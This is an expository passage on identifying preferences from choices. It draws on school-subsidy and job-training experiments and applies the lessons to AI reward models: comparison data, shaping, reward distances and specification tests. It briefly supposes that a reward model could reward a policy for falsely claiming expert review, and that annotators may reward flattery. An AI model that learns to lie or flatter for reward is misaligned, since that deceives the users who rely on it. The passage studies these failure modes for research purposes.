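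Predicting attendance under the subsidy is also easier than predicting how much the subsidy changes it. Todd and Wolpin measured the effect in three ways, by comparing programme villages with control villages, comparing programme villages before and after, and combining the two. For girls aged 12 to 15, the measured increase ranged from 7.9 to 10.3 points. The model predicted an increase of 10.1 points for girls in the programme villages and one slightly below the measured range for girls in the control villages. It predicted effects of a similar size for boys, but the measured effects were smaller and mostly indistinguishable from zero.

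The model could be nearly right about boys' attendance with the subsidy but wrong about the subsidy's effect because its predictions for 12- to 15-year-olds without the subsidy tended to be a few points too low. Adding an exaggerated effect to a low starting point can give the right total. Todd and Wolpin measured the predicted effect from actual attendance without the subsidy, so their comparison of effects left out the model's error about that attendance. A stricter test would have used the model's predictions both with and without the subsidy.

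The model may have been wrong about landless boys, or the landless sample may have been too small to show the effect. In the full experiment, which included families with land, the effect on boys was larger, about the same as the effect on girls.

Even a perfect forecast would have shown only that the model captured what parents wanted. The government introduced the subsidy because it wanted children to have more schooling than their parents were choosing. An analyst could use the estimates to work out how to change parents' choices, but the test could not show how much schooling the government should aim for. Designers face the same problem if they want candour from an AI system but their annotators prefer flattery.

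### Designing a better subsidy

After testing the model, Todd and Wolpin used it to compare programmes that nobody had tried. It predicted that girls would complete 6.29 years of school on average and boys 6.42 without any subsidy. If the programme had existed throughout their parents' marriage, both would complete about half a year more.

The model predicted that removing the subsidy for grades 3 to 5 would lose about 30 per cent of the programme's gain in schooling for girls and 33 per cent for boys, even though nearly all children attended those grades without being paid to. Payments for younger children made the family less dependent on what an older brother or sister could earn. The model predicted no loss in families with one child and a loss of about 35 per cent in families with five or more.

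The economists then simulated removing the subsidy below grade 6 and multiplying the payments for grades 6 to 9 by 1.43, which kept the cost at about 26,000 pesos per family over its lifetime. The predicted gain in schooling was about a quarter larger than under the original programme, an increase of 0.14 years for girls and 0.11 for boys. However, slightly more children would finish fewer than six years of school, and families whose children left before grade 6 would get nothing.

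The model predicted that a grant of 5,000 pesos a year with no attendance requirement would produce about a fifth of the original programme's gain in schooling, at roughly ten times the cost.

The experiment could not confirm these predictions, because all eligible families faced the same payment schedule. The redesign is fairly close to what the model had been tested on, since it pays for the same behaviour at higher rates. The long-run figures are less reliable, because when Todd and Wolpin simulated families from the time of marriage, the model underpredicted attendance at ages 12 to 15 by 6 to 10 percentage points even without a subsidy.

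### Using the experiment to estimate the model

Orazio Attanasio, Costas Meghir and Ana Santiago (2012) also modelled the effect of PROGRESA, but estimated their model on both the control and the programme villages. Todd and Wolpin (2009) compare the two approaches in *Structural Estimation and Policy Evaluation in Developing Countries*. The model of Attanasio and colleagues assumes that each child's choice between school and work doesn't depend on their siblings' choices, and that families don't decide whether to have more children. It also allows the programme to make school more or less attractive apart from the money, and they needed data from families who had taken part to estimate this effect.

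Shame is one reason to estimate a model on both the control and the programme villages. Suppose some families are ashamed to take money from the government. Nobody in a control village has had the chance to refuse it, so researchers cannot use data from those villages alone to estimate how strong the dislike is. A model estimated there could forecast badly even if it described everything else about the families correctly. By including the programme villages, Attanasio and colleagues could use more of the variation that the experiment had created, but they could no longer test the model on data they had not used to estimate it.

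They too found that moving the subsidy to higher grades would work well, raising attendance at ages 15 and 16 by as much as 100 per cent. Todd and Wolpin call the agreement between the two studies perhaps surprising, given how much the models differ. Comparing results from two separate teams is a robustness check of the kind Leamer recommended. But both teams used data from the same experiment and assumed that people plan ahead in much the same way, so the agreement cannot show that those assumptions are right. They also reported the gain in different units, so it is hard to say how closely their results agree.

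Economists can also estimate preferences from people who received a programme and test the predictions on those who did not. Esther Duflo, Rema Hanna and Stephen Ryan (2012) did this for teachers in rural India. A charity randomly chose 60 of 120 schools, gave their teachers cameras, and had a pupil photograph them at the start and end of each day. It paid these teachers 1,000 rupees a month for 20 days' work, adding or subtracting 50 rupees for each day above or below 20, with a minimum of 500. Attendance averaged 79 per cent in the schools with cameras and 58 per cent in the others, where pay was flat.

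Duflo and colleagues studied a scheme that paid teachers nothing extra for the second to the tenth day of work in a month and 50 rupees for each day after that. Because the reward for coming in depended on how many days a teacher had already worked that month, they could estimate how teachers weighed money against a day off using data from the paid schools alone. They then removed the incentive from the model and forecast attendance in the schools with flat pay. The paid schools also had cameras to photograph teachers, while the flat-pay schools did not. If being photographed had itself raised attendance, the researchers would have attributed that effect to other causes and forecast too much attendance in the flat-pay schools. The forecast was accurate, so they concluded that the cameras added little beyond the pay. They also calculated a payment scheme that would achieve the same attendance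 for 22 per cent less.

### Why forecasts fail

Some predictions fail because the model is wrong about who makes the choices. Manuela Angelucci and Orazio Attanasio (2013) studied how families in Mexican cities spent money from the same programme. A standard model of household spending, estimated on families without the programme, predicted that families receiving the money would spend a smaller share of their budget on food as they became better off, but the share rose. Their explanation is that the programme paid the money to women, while the model treated each household as a single person with one set of tastes. Among households headed by single women, the model's estimates stayed stable after the programme arrived, which supports this explanation.

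A model can also work in one place and fail in another. Jeremy Lise, Shannon Seitz and Jeffrey Smith (2015) tested a model of job search against a Canadian experiment that topped up the earnings of people who left welfare for full-time work. They set the model's parameters using data from the control group, separately for two provinces. The model predicted very well how quickly people in British Columbia would move into work, but it predicted faster moves than occurred in New Brunswick. To match the data, the researchers had to assume that looking for a job took more effort in New Brunswick than in British Columbia.

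The choice of what to compare also matters. Some observers of PROGRESA feared that village shops would raise prices once families had more cash, but simple comparisons of average prices found no difference. *Structural Modelling in Policymaking* (2018) describes how Attanasio and Elena Pastorino re-examined the question using a model in which shops give discounts for larger quantities. The model predicted that these discounts would grow, and in the experiment's data small quantities did become more expensive and large ones cheaper. Checking only the average price would have missed this effect, and could also have led an analyst to accept a model that got both changes wrong.

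Economists forecast the effect of a merger on prices by estimating how customers would switch between products if prices changed, then calculating what prices the merged firm would set. Craig Peters (2006) compared such forecasts with the fares that followed five US airline mergers in the 1980s and found that they were generally inaccurate. Much of the error came from changes in the airlines' costs or in how they competed, which the model did not allow for. The price forecast could therefore be wrong even if the model of customers was correct.

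Parag Pathak and Peng Shi forecast which schools Boston families would choose under a plan that changed where they could apply, and recorded the forecasts before the plan took effect. In one of the two grades they studied, a simple rule of thumb did as well as their structural models. The main problem was that they also had to forecast who would apply. When they used the actual applicants instead, the structural models did better than the rule of thumb. If a reward model fails after release, engineers could similarly retest it on the prompts users actually sent.

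The best-known failure in this literature involved estimates of a US job-training programme's effect, not a model of preferences. Robert LaLonde (1986) used a randomised trial of the programme to test whether economists could have found its effect without the randomisation. He replaced the trial's control group with people from national surveys and applied the usual statistical corrections for differences between the groups. The resulting estimates varied widely between methods and were often far from the experimental result.

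James Heckman and Joseph Hotz (1989) proposed a test for rejecting bad methods of estimating a training programme's effect without randomisation. They applied each method to data from before the training, when the true effect was zero, and rejected those that showed an effect. This narrowed the range of estimates, but it remained wide. In later work on another training programme, the data mattered as much as the method. Comparisons without randomisation came close to the experimental result only when the two groups had answered the same surveys, lived in the same local labour markets and supplied detailed information about what led people to enrol.

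The perceived failure of these methods encouraged many economists to rely on experiments and distrust elaborate models, although LaLonde had not tested forecasts based on estimated preferences. The dispute continues. Rust (2014) favours using economic theory but warns in *The Limits of Inference with Theory* that it is not a panacea.

More detailed models have not reliably produced better forecasts. Phillippe Leite, Ambar Narayan and Emmanuel Skoufias (2015) predicted the effects of school subsidies in Mexico and Ecuador with a much simpler model than those described above. It did not account for planning ahead and treated each child separately, yet its forecasts agreed well with the experimental results.

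*Evaluating Ex Ante Counterfactual Predictions Using Ex Post Causal Inference* (Gechter, Samii and colleagues, 2018) compared several methods for choosing which children in Morocco should receive a school subsidy. The researchers based the choices on the Mexican experiment and Moroccan data from before any subsidy, then scored them against a later Moroccan experiment. The two best methods were a simple one, which assumed that Moroccan children would respond like Mexican children of the same age and sex, and a dynamic structural model based on that of Attanasio and colleagues. These two did about equally well, even though they selected fairly different children. A machine-learning method that searched for finer differences between children did worse, apparently because it picked up patterns peculiar to Mexico. A more flexible structural model also did worse, because it overfitted. These were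 preliminary results for one pair of countries, so they do not settle which method is best in general.

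## What can comparison data reveal about a reward, and what can no test detect?

If child wages had not varied, two quite different accounts of what Mexican parents wanted would have fitted the school attendance data equally well. Economists call two models observationally equivalent when they imply the same probability for every choice the data could record. No test on such choices can separate the two models, however many choices are recorded, because a test compares the observed choices with a model's predictions, and their predictions are identical.

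Many different rewards are equivalent in this way for any set of comparisons. Some differences between them don't affect the trained policy, so nobody needs to resolve them. Others could decide whether the policy behaves well, even though no one can detect them from the annotators' choices.

### What a comparison leaves open

Since the Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two responses to the same prompt, an engineer could add any number to all the scores for one prompt, and a different number to all the scores for another, without changing a single choice probability. Take the panicking presenter and a second prompt that asks for a bread recipe:

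| Prompt and response | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 | Chance of winning the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation, warm reply | 2 | −2 | 4 | 73% |
| Presentation, blunt reply | 1 | −3 | 2 | 27% |
| Bread, clear recipe | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 88% |
| Bread, muddled recipe | −1.5 | 1.5 | −3 | 12% |
| Noise scale (σ) | 1 | 1 | 2 | |

Reward 2 subtracts 4 from both of reward 1's presentation scores and adds 3 to both of its bread scores. The warm reply scores higher than the clear recipe under reward 1 but much lower under reward 2. Annotators never choose between the warm reply and the recipe, so their choices cannot show which reward is right.

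Reward 3 doubles every score in reward 1 and also doubles the size of the shocks. With a noise scale of σ, the choice probability is

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))/σ)]

and only the ratio of the gap to σ affects it. The usual formula sets σ to 1. This is a normalisation, meaning a convention that picks one reward out of a set of equivalent ones.

Economists can sometimes estimate σ, the size of the noise, because people's choices involve money. Todd and Wolpin describe a model of whether women take paid work, in which each dollar of consumption from a job adds one unit of utility. With data only on who works, an analyst can estimate only how large the women's tastes are relative to the noise. The analyst can estimate the noise itself if some characteristic raises the wage a woman can earn without affecting how much she likes being at home. The utility of the extra wage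 is known, so if it changes few women's decisions, the noise must be large. A comparison between two chatbot responses includes nothing whose utility is known in advance, so it can't be used to estimate σ this way.

If annotators always picked the better response, their choices would reveal a ranking but not the size of any gap. Noisy choices can reveal more about a reward, because people make more mistakes when two options are close. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves this, assuming unlimited data and the correct formula for the noise. Because that formula could be wrong, engineers also need specification tests of the choice rule.

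### Which uses depend on the missing information

Best-of-N sampling picks the same response under all three rewards, since it only ranks responses to a single prompt. Training is also unaffected by the constants. If it fully maximises the average score minus the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the trained policy gives each response a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(r/λ)

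where λ is the weight on the penalty. Adding 5 to every score for a prompt multiplies all these terms by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are made to sum to one.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this cancellation. It trains the policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model, and engineers can then work backwards from the trained policy to the reward it implies. Rawat does this for a small example in which the choice is whether to keep or replace a bus engine. The recovered rewards are 0.76 too low when mileage is low and 0.10 too high when it is high. The difference in reward between keeping and replacing is exactly right in both cases, so these constant errors don't affect the choice.

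The scale does affect training, because the formula depends on r/λ. Suppose the starting policy writes the warm and blunt replies equally often and λ is 1. Reward 1 raises the warm reply's share to 73 per cent, and reward 3, which has twice the scale, raises it to 88 per cent. Doubling λ would bring the share back to 73 per cent. Engineers who tune λ by checking the resulting policy can compensate for an arbitrary scale, but a value of λ that worked with one reward model may be wrong for another.

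Comparing scores across prompts is less safe, because comparison data doesn't determine the constant added to each prompt's scores. These constants affect which responses an engineer discards for scoring below zero, and which prompts have the lowest scores and so appear to be where an AI system does badly. An engineer can still compare two policies by their average scores if both answer the same prompts, since the constants then cancel. The gap between two responses' scores also doesn't show whether a user would prefer the better response to no response.

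The unknown noise also makes it hard to compare annotators. Designers who wanted to give more weight to those who care most could not identify them from these choices alone, because careful annotators also produce large gaps.

### When choices have later consequences

A driver who turns left also determines which turns are available next. The choice therefore reflects both the immediate reward and the value of everything that may follow, and the analyst can't observe the two separately. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count how many reward values this leaves undetermined. With 100 situations and 4 possible actions in each, there are 400 rewards to estimate. The four choice probabilities in each situation sum to one, so the data provide only 300 independent numbers. This leaves one number per situation undetermined, even if the analyst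 knows the noise scale, how much the driver discounts the future and where each action leads.

These free numbers correspond to values the driver might place on being in each situation. For any such values, an analyst can find a reward that fits the driver's behaviour perfectly. The simplest choice is to set them all to zero, which makes the reward the logarithm of each action's probability. That amounts to assuming that the driver cares only about the current turn.

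Andrew Ng and colleagues described a closely related way of changing a reward in 1999, called potential-based shaping. Choose a number Φ, the potential, for each situation, and change the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′ to

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, the weight on rewards one step later. Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 10 in the city centre and 0 everywhere else. Entering the centre now earns an extra 9 points. Leaving on the next step costs 10, which is worth 9 at the time of entry, so the two cancel. If the driver stays for a step before leaving, staying costs 1 point, and the total is 9 − 0.9 − 8.1, which is again zero. Every route is worth as much as before, so the driver takes the same routes. From those routes, nobody could tell whether the driver enjoys arriving in the centre and hates leaving it.

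The difference can matter when the roads change. Suppose the analyst has attached the 9 points to a particular left turn, because that turn always led to the centre. The city then diverts the road around the centre. The turn still earns 9 points under the estimated reward, but no later penalty cancels them, so the model wrongly predicts that the driver will keep turning left. If the analyst had attached the points to arriving in the centre, the turn would no longer lead to them. Skalse and colleagues prove an extreme version of this problem. If the reward may depend on where an action leads, a reward that fits perfectly in one environment can imply any average reward for actions whose consequences change in another.

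Rawat and Rust credit Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller (1993), Rust (1994), and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002) with showing that choices alone do not identify the reward in economic models of such decisions. Comparisons can reveal more about the reward than records of behaviour can. Skalse and colleagues show that if people compare fragments of every length, including single steps, and the noise scale is known, the comparisons determine every reward except those for impossible steps. If people compare only complete sequences, shaping can still change the rewards for individual steps without changing the comparisons. Annotators usually judge a chatbot response, which is a sequence of words, as a whole, so their choices can identify how much better one response is than another, but not how much credit each word deserves.

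### Pinning the reward down

One solution is to assume that the reward for one action is known in every situation. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of readers of serialised fiction, who decide after each chapter whether to continue. The researchers assumed that quitting is worth zero. In an invented example, 80 per cent of readers continue to the current chapter, half of those would continue to the next, the noise scale is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9.

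Odds of four to one mean that going on is worth log 4, or 1.386, more than quitting. Quitting is worth 0, so going on is worth 1.386 in total, including the option of reading the next chapter. When half of readers quit, having that option is worth log 2, or 0.693, which is 0.624 after discounting. The current chapter is therefore worth 1.386 − 0.624, or 0.762.

The assumption about quitting affects this answer, but the data cannot test it. If quitting were worth 1, perhaps because readers were glad to have their evenings back, the same choices would imply that the chapter was worth 0.86:

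| | Quitting is worth 0 | Quitting is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated reward for reading the chapter | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Share who read it now | 80% | 80% |
| Share who would read it for a one-off payment worth 1 | 92% | 92% |
| Share who would read it if the story ended there | 68% | 47% |

Both versions give the same forecast for the payment, which adds a known amount to one action without changing its consequences. A correct forecast of the payment's effect therefore would not show which assumption about quitting was right. The two versions give different forecasts for ending the story, which changes what reading leads to. Rawat and Rust report that Myrto Kalouptsidi, Paul Scott and Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues showed more generally that some counterfactual predictions are the same for every reward consistent with the data, even though the data do not identify the reward. An analyst who needs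 only those predictions can use any of those rewards.

Engineers could use the same device to compare scores across prompts, for example by giving a plain refusal a score of zero on every prompt. The comparison would rest on the assumption that a refusal is equally good on every prompt. That assumption is false, because a refusal is a good response to a request for dangerous instructions but a bad one to a nervous presenter who asks for help.

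Observing people in more than one environment can replace some of these assumptions. Cao and colleagues prove that if someone has the same reward in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences, their choices identify the reward up to a single constant. Observing the person in one environment under two different discount factors can also identify it this way. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a condition that analysts can check. With n situations, there are 2n unknown values, one for each situation in each environment. Because the reward is the same in both environments, each combination of situation and action gives an equation linking these values. The reward is identified up to a constant exactly when 2n − 1 of these equations are independent.

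This condition always fails if the situation includes something that nobody's actions affect, such as the weather. A driver may love sunshine, but no route brings more of it, so we can't learn from the driver's routes how much they enjoy it. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments solves this problem. A prompt is similar, because the annotator does not choose it. Extra annotators and new policies would not help determine the constant for each prompt, but that constant does not affect which response to the prompt is best.

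### A dislike that nobody had a chance to show

As with the Mexican school subsidy, the choices of people who were never offered a programme cannot reveal how ashamed they would be to take part. Economists call this shame stigma, and Todd and Wolpin work out its consequences for a welfare benefit for unmarried women who have children and do not work. In a simplified version of the model, a woman with other income y can get one of three utilities:

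- working: y + w
- not working and claiming: y + b + α − φ
- not working and not claiming: y + α

Here w is her wage, b is the benefit, α is how much she values being at home, and φ is how much she dislikes claiming the benefit. If she is not working, she claims it whenever φ is less than b.

Suppose a government tests a benefit of 300 dollars a month in a randomised experiment. Women in the control group cannot claim it, so they choose between working and staying at home without it, and φ affects neither option. Estimates based on the control group would therefore fit equally well whether the average dislike of claiming was worth 200 dollars or 400. Suppose this dislike is normally distributed across women with a standard deviation of 100 dollars. Among women who would stay at home in any case, 84 per cent would claim if the average were 200 dollars, but only 16 per cent if it were 400.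 A forecast that assumed the wrong average would also be wrong about how many women would give up work, since only those willing to claim the benefit would do so because of it.

The women who were offered the benefit do provide evidence, because some of them are eligible and do not work, yet still do not claim it. The analyst has to be sure that these women are eligible. Todd and Wolpin point out that errors in recorded income could make ineligible women appear to refuse the money.

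An analyst could therefore estimate the model on the women who were offered the benefit and use it to forecast how many of the women who were not offered it work. This would test the estimates of the wage and the value of being at home. It would be a poor test of the stigma estimate, because the forecast for women who cannot claim the benefit does not use that estimate.

Such effects can be hard to separate even with data on participants. In the case of the Mexican school subsidy, Wolpin found that the model of Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago, which included such an effect, was observationally equivalent to one without it. Families received the subsidy automatically if their children attended school, so nobody could reveal a dislike of it by sending a child to school and turning down the money.

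### Features that never differ within a pair

Reward models have the same problem with features of the responses. Suppose none of the training responses falsely claims that an expert has checked the answer. Write a response's score as q + κx, where x is 1 if it makes this claim and 0 otherwise, κ is the effect of the claim and q covers everything else. The gap between two responses is

q(A) − q(B) + κ(x(A) − x(B))

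In every training pair both values of x are zero, so κ disappears and a reward model with κ = 3 fits exactly as well as one with κ = −3. If a policy later starts making the claim, the first model predicts that a response containing it will win 95 per cent of comparisons with otherwise equal responses, and the second predicts 5 per cent. Training on the first would teach the policy to lie. A random holdout cannot distinguish the two models, because the claim is missing from the held-out pairs as well.

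Comparisons can't identify a feature's effect on reward if the feature never differs within a pair, even if it varies a great deal across the dataset. For example, if both responses to every medical question advise seeing a doctor, and no other response does, the effect of that advice can't be distinguished from a constant added to the reward of every response to a medical question. If two features always appear together, the comparisons identify only their combined effect.

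A neural network will still give the unseen claim some score, but that score depends on the network's starting weights, design and training method, not on anyone's opinion of the claim. Such values can be arbitrary. In an example from Rawat, algorithms learned the value of actions from a fixed set of records in which nobody replaced a high-mileage bus engine. One algorithm valued this action at 0 and another at −2.78, while the true value was 4.31.

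Before anyone compares the pairs, engineers can look for such gaps by listing the features that matter and counting how many pairs differ in each. They can then write new pairs where there are too few. This works only for features they think of, and a policy under training may find others.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

Many differences between rewards are harmless, so a useful measure of distance has to ignore them. Subtracting one set of scores from the other would not work, because it would put a reward far from a copy of itself multiplied by 100, and would put two rewards with tiny scores close together even if they ranked everything in opposite orders.

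Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed a better measure in 2020, called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. For single responses with no later consequences, its first step amounts to subtracting the average score for each prompt. Its second step computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two sets of adjusted scores and converts it into a distance:

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for a perfect positive correlation and 1 for a perfect negative correlation. In the table of presentation and bread scores, the raw values of rewards 1 and 2 have a correlation of −0.56, so the two rewards appear to disagree. Subtracting each prompt's average gives both rewards the same values, 0.5 and −0.5 for the presentation and 1 and −1 for the bread, so the distance between them is 0. A reward that preferred the blunt reply by one point but agreed about the bread would be at a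 distance of 0.45 from both.

For sequences, EPIC also has to remove shaping. It replaces the reward R for taking action a in situation s and arriving in s′ with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where E is an average over situations S and S′ and actions A, drawn at random from distributions that the analyst chooses. Any potential Φ cancels out of this expression.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) argues that EPIC ignores too few of the differences between rewards. Suppose an action leads to either of two situations with equal probability. One reward pays 10 for the first and 0 for the second, while another pays 5 for both. A policy that maximises its average total reward would behave identically under the two, but EPIC can assign them a large distance. STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, averages over the situations an action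 can lead to, removes any shaping, rescales each reward to a standard size and then measures the distance. Removing the shaping requires an estimate of how much reward some fixed policy would earn from each situation, which engineers can get by running the policy, without a formula for how the environment works.

A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. It also limits how much damage a substitute reward can do. Suppose training replaces one policy with another that the substitute scores at least as highly. Then

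loss of true reward ≤ U × (best − worst achievable true reward) × distance

where U is a constant that does not depend on the two rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove a matching lower limit too, so a large distance means that some change of policy would look harmless under the substitute but do real damage. They show that EPIC provides neither guarantee for this kind of loss.

They also compared the measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 situations and 4 actions. The true reward lost by optimising the wrong reward had a correlation of 0.78 with EPIC and 0.86 with the equivalent version of STARC. In a simulated robot-arm task with continuous movement, they had to estimate STARC distances from samples. The estimated distance was 0.90 between two equivalent rewards, where it should have been 0, and 1.71 between two opposite rewards. The estimates still ranked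 the rewards in the expected order, but their sizes were unreliable.

Both measures treat a reward and its double as identical. This is right for a policy that only maximises the reward, but RLHF also penalises movement away from the starting policy, so scale matters. With the same penalty weight, rewards 1 and 3 produced warm replies 73 and 88 per cent of the time, even though the distance between them is zero. Engineers would need to compare the scales separately.

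Measuring a distance also requires a second reward. In a simulated task this can be the true reward, but no one has specified a true reward for tact or candour. Engineers can still measure the distances between several reward models fitted to the same comparison data. If the models agree on the training pairs but differ widely on a new policy's responses, the data do not determine how to score those responses. Close agreement is weaker evidence that the data do determine the scores, because networks with the same design may extrapolate in the same way.

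## Can specification tests show that the assumed model of human choice is wrong?

Noisy choices reveal the size of a reward gap only if the assumed formula for the noise is right. Nearly all reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, but its popularity is weak evidence that it is correct. Seshadri and Ugander (2020) remark in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* that analysts adopt the logit model more often because it is easy to work with than because they have weighed its assumptions.

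A specification test checks whether the data contain a pattern that the assumed model rules out. Two responses, A and B, are not enough to test the Bradley-Terry model, because some reward gap predicts exactly whatever share of annotators picks A over B. With three responses, the model rules out some combinations of pairwise shares.

### Three responses, two gaps

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of choosing A over B equal r(A) − r(B), and the log-odds of choosing B over C equal r(B) − r(C). When we add the two, r(B) cancels and leaves r(A) − r(C). Therefore

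log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C) = log-odds(A over C)

Two of the shares determine the third, so an analyst can predict it and compare the prediction with the data.

Suppose annotators make 1,000 choices on each pair, choosing A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 70 per cent of the time. The log-odds of 0.70 are 0.847, so the log-odds of A over C should be 1.695, which means A should win 84.5 per cent of the time. If A instead wins 75 per cent of the time, the log-odds are 1.099, which is 0.596 lower than predicted.

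To test whether chance could explain the discrepancy, we need its standard error. The log-odds of a share p estimated from n choices have a variance of about 1/(np(1 − p)), which is 0.0048 for each of the 70 per cent shares and 0.0053 for the 75 per cent share. The three variances add up to 0.0149, so the standard error is 0.122 and z is 0.596/0.122, or about 4.9. If the model were right, a discrepancy this large would occur in about one in a million samples.

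The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model cannot match all the observed shares exactly, and predicts 66, 66 and 79 per cent. It still ranks A above B and B above C, as most annotators do. No other model could be more accurate, because accuracy depends only on which response wins more often, whereas the specification test also depends on how often it wins.

The test checks whether the annotators' choices fit the restriction, not whether the choices are good. Annotators who always leaned towards flattery could satisfy the restriction perfectly, and annotators who shared the designers' values could violate it.

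### Red buses, blue buses and spelling mistakes

Luce required that the odds between two options not depend on what else is available. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. Bierlaire's *Nested logit models* works through the standard counterexample, in which a commuter can drive or take a bus, and both take equally long. The logit model gives each a probability of one half. If some buses are red and others blue, but they are otherwise identical, the model gives each of the three options a probability of one third, so the probability of driving falls.

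Hardly anyone would stop driving because a second colour of bus was added, so the car should keep its half and the two buses should share the other half. The model gets this wrong because it gives each bus an independent shock, although whatever makes a commuter like the red bus today also makes the blue one attractive. Seshadri and Ugander trace such objections back at least to the economist Gérard Debreu's review of Luce's book.

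IIA restricts annotators' choices even when they compare only two responses at a time. In a choice among A, B and C, the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C equal the odds of A over C by arithmetic. IIA requires the odds in each pair to be the same as in the three-way choice, so the pairwise odds must satisfy the same equation. Taking logarithms gives the restriction on three responses, which is that the log odds of A over B plus the log odds of B over C equal the log odds of A over C.

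Responses sampled from one policy are often as alike as the two buses. Suppose annotators compare a blunt reply, a warm reply with a spelling mistake, and the same warm reply with the mistake corrected:

| Comparison | Share choosing the first |
|---|---|
| Corrected warm reply or misspelt warm reply | 95% |
| Blunt reply or misspelt warm reply | 55% |
| Blunt reply or corrected warm reply | 52% |

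These choices are sensible, because annotators disagree about warmth and correcting the spelling mistake wins over only a few of them. But from the first two rows, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 94 per cent would choose the corrected warm reply over the blunt one, when only 48 per cent do. The model infers a very large difference in reward from the near-unanimous vote on spelling, but annotators nearly all agreed because the two warm replies differ in nothing else.

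### Comparing two estimates that should agree

*Specification Tests in Econometrics* (Hausman, 1978) gives a general method for building such tests. The analyst estimates the same quantity in two ways. The first estimate relies on the full assumed model, so it is as precise as possible if the model is right but biased if it is wrong. The second relies on fewer assumptions, so it is less precise but is not biased by the error the analyst is worried about. If the model is right, the two estimates should differ only by chance.

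The analyst also needs to know how large a difference chance could produce. Hausman used the fact that, in large samples, an efficient estimate is uncorrelated with its difference from the other estimate. If they were correlated, one could make the efficient estimate still more precise by adding or subtracting a fraction of the difference, which contradicts its being efficient. It follows that

variance of the difference = variance of the robust estimate − variance of the efficient estimate

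We can apply this test to the example with shares of 70, 70 and 75 per cent. The robust estimate of the gap between A and C uses only the 1,000 direct choices between them. It is 1.099, with a variance of 0.00533. The efficient estimate also uses the indirect evidence through B, weighting each source by its precision. It is 1.313, with a variance of 0.00342. The difference of 0.214 has a standard error of 0.044, so z is again 4.9.

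Hausman hoped that such tests would be powerful in the cases that matter, because misspecification is likely to be serious only when the two estimates differ substantially.

### The clothes-dryer test

Hausman and McFadden (1981), in *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model*, applied the method to IIA. If the odds between the remaining options don't depend on an option that the analyst removes, then removing it should leave the estimated tastes about the same. The test has four steps:

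1. Fit the logit model to everyone's choices among all the options.
2. Remove one or more options, keep only the people who chose one of the rest, and fit the model again.
3. Take the difference between the two sets of coefficients and compute T, defined below.
4. Reject the logit model if T is too large for a chi-square distribution, whose degrees of freedom usually equal the number of coefficients compared.

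T = (b₂ − b₁)′ (V₂ − V₁)⁻¹ (b₂ − b₁)

Here b₁ and b₂ are the coefficients from the first and second fits, and V₁ and V₂ are their estimated covariance matrices. With a single coefficient, T is the squared difference between the two estimates divided by the difference in their variances.

Hausman and McFadden tried this on 1,408 American households that had an electric clothes dryer, a gas dryer or no dryer. They suspected that the two kinds of dryer were like the two buses, since a household that wants one for reasons the survey missed will probably want the other too. When they removed the households without a dryer, the coefficient on running costs almost tripled, while the one on purchase price stayed the same. T was 20.9 with 6 degrees of freedom, above the 1 per cent critical value of 16.8.

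The rejected model also implied that households discounted future running costs at a strangely high rate, about 120 per cent a year, as if a dollar next year were worth less than 50 cents today. The second fit implied about 40 per cent, which is still high but in line with other studies of appliances. The two fits would lead to very different forecasts of the demand for efficient dryers.

The rejection does not prove that IIA was the faulty assumption. Hausman and McFadden stress that they were testing IIA and their choice of variables together. They used 1975 prices for dryers that households might have bought years earlier, and they assumed that residents chose their own dryers, though some landlords may have chosen them. A pass would also have been inconclusive, because some violations of IIA leave the coefficients unchanged.

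The test needs some changes before an engineer can apply it to a reward model. Removing an option from a pair leaves no choice to study, so the engineer would need either to have annotators pick the best of several responses or to remove whole categories of pairs. For example, the engineer could fit one reward model to all the comparisons and another only to those between dissimilar responses, then check whether the two models agree. The engineer should compare their reward gaps on a fixed set of pairs rather than their weights, since very different weights can produce the same scores. Hausman's shortcut for the variance may also fail, because engineers often stop training a network before it reaches the maximum likelihood. Refitting both models on many resampled datasets would show directly how much the difference between them varies by chance.

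### A test for many items at once

With 20 items there are 1,140 different sets of three, and checking them one at a time would produce many false alarms. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, combine all the pairs into one statistic. (Bradley-Terry-Luce is another name for the Bradley-Terry model.) They give each item i a positive score πᵢ, which is proportional to exp(r) when the model holds. The probability p that item j beats item i should then be πⱼ/(πᵢ + πⱼ), or equivalently

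(πᵢ + πⱼ)p − πⱼ = 0

The test estimates the sum of the squares of the left-hand side over all pairs. If j wins Z of its k comparisons with i, the pair contributes

(πᵢ + πⱼ)² × Z(Z − 1)/(k(k − 1)) − 2πⱼ(πᵢ + πⱼ) × Z/k + πⱼ²

The first term contains an estimate of p². The obvious estimate, (Z/k)², is too high on average because squaring turns random errors in both directions into positive ones. If p is 0.5 and there are two judgements, (Z/k)² averages 0.375 instead of 0.25. The fraction Z(Z − 1)/(k(k − 1)), which is the share of pairs of judgements in which both favour j, averages exactly 0.25. The test therefore needs at least two judgements of each pair of items.

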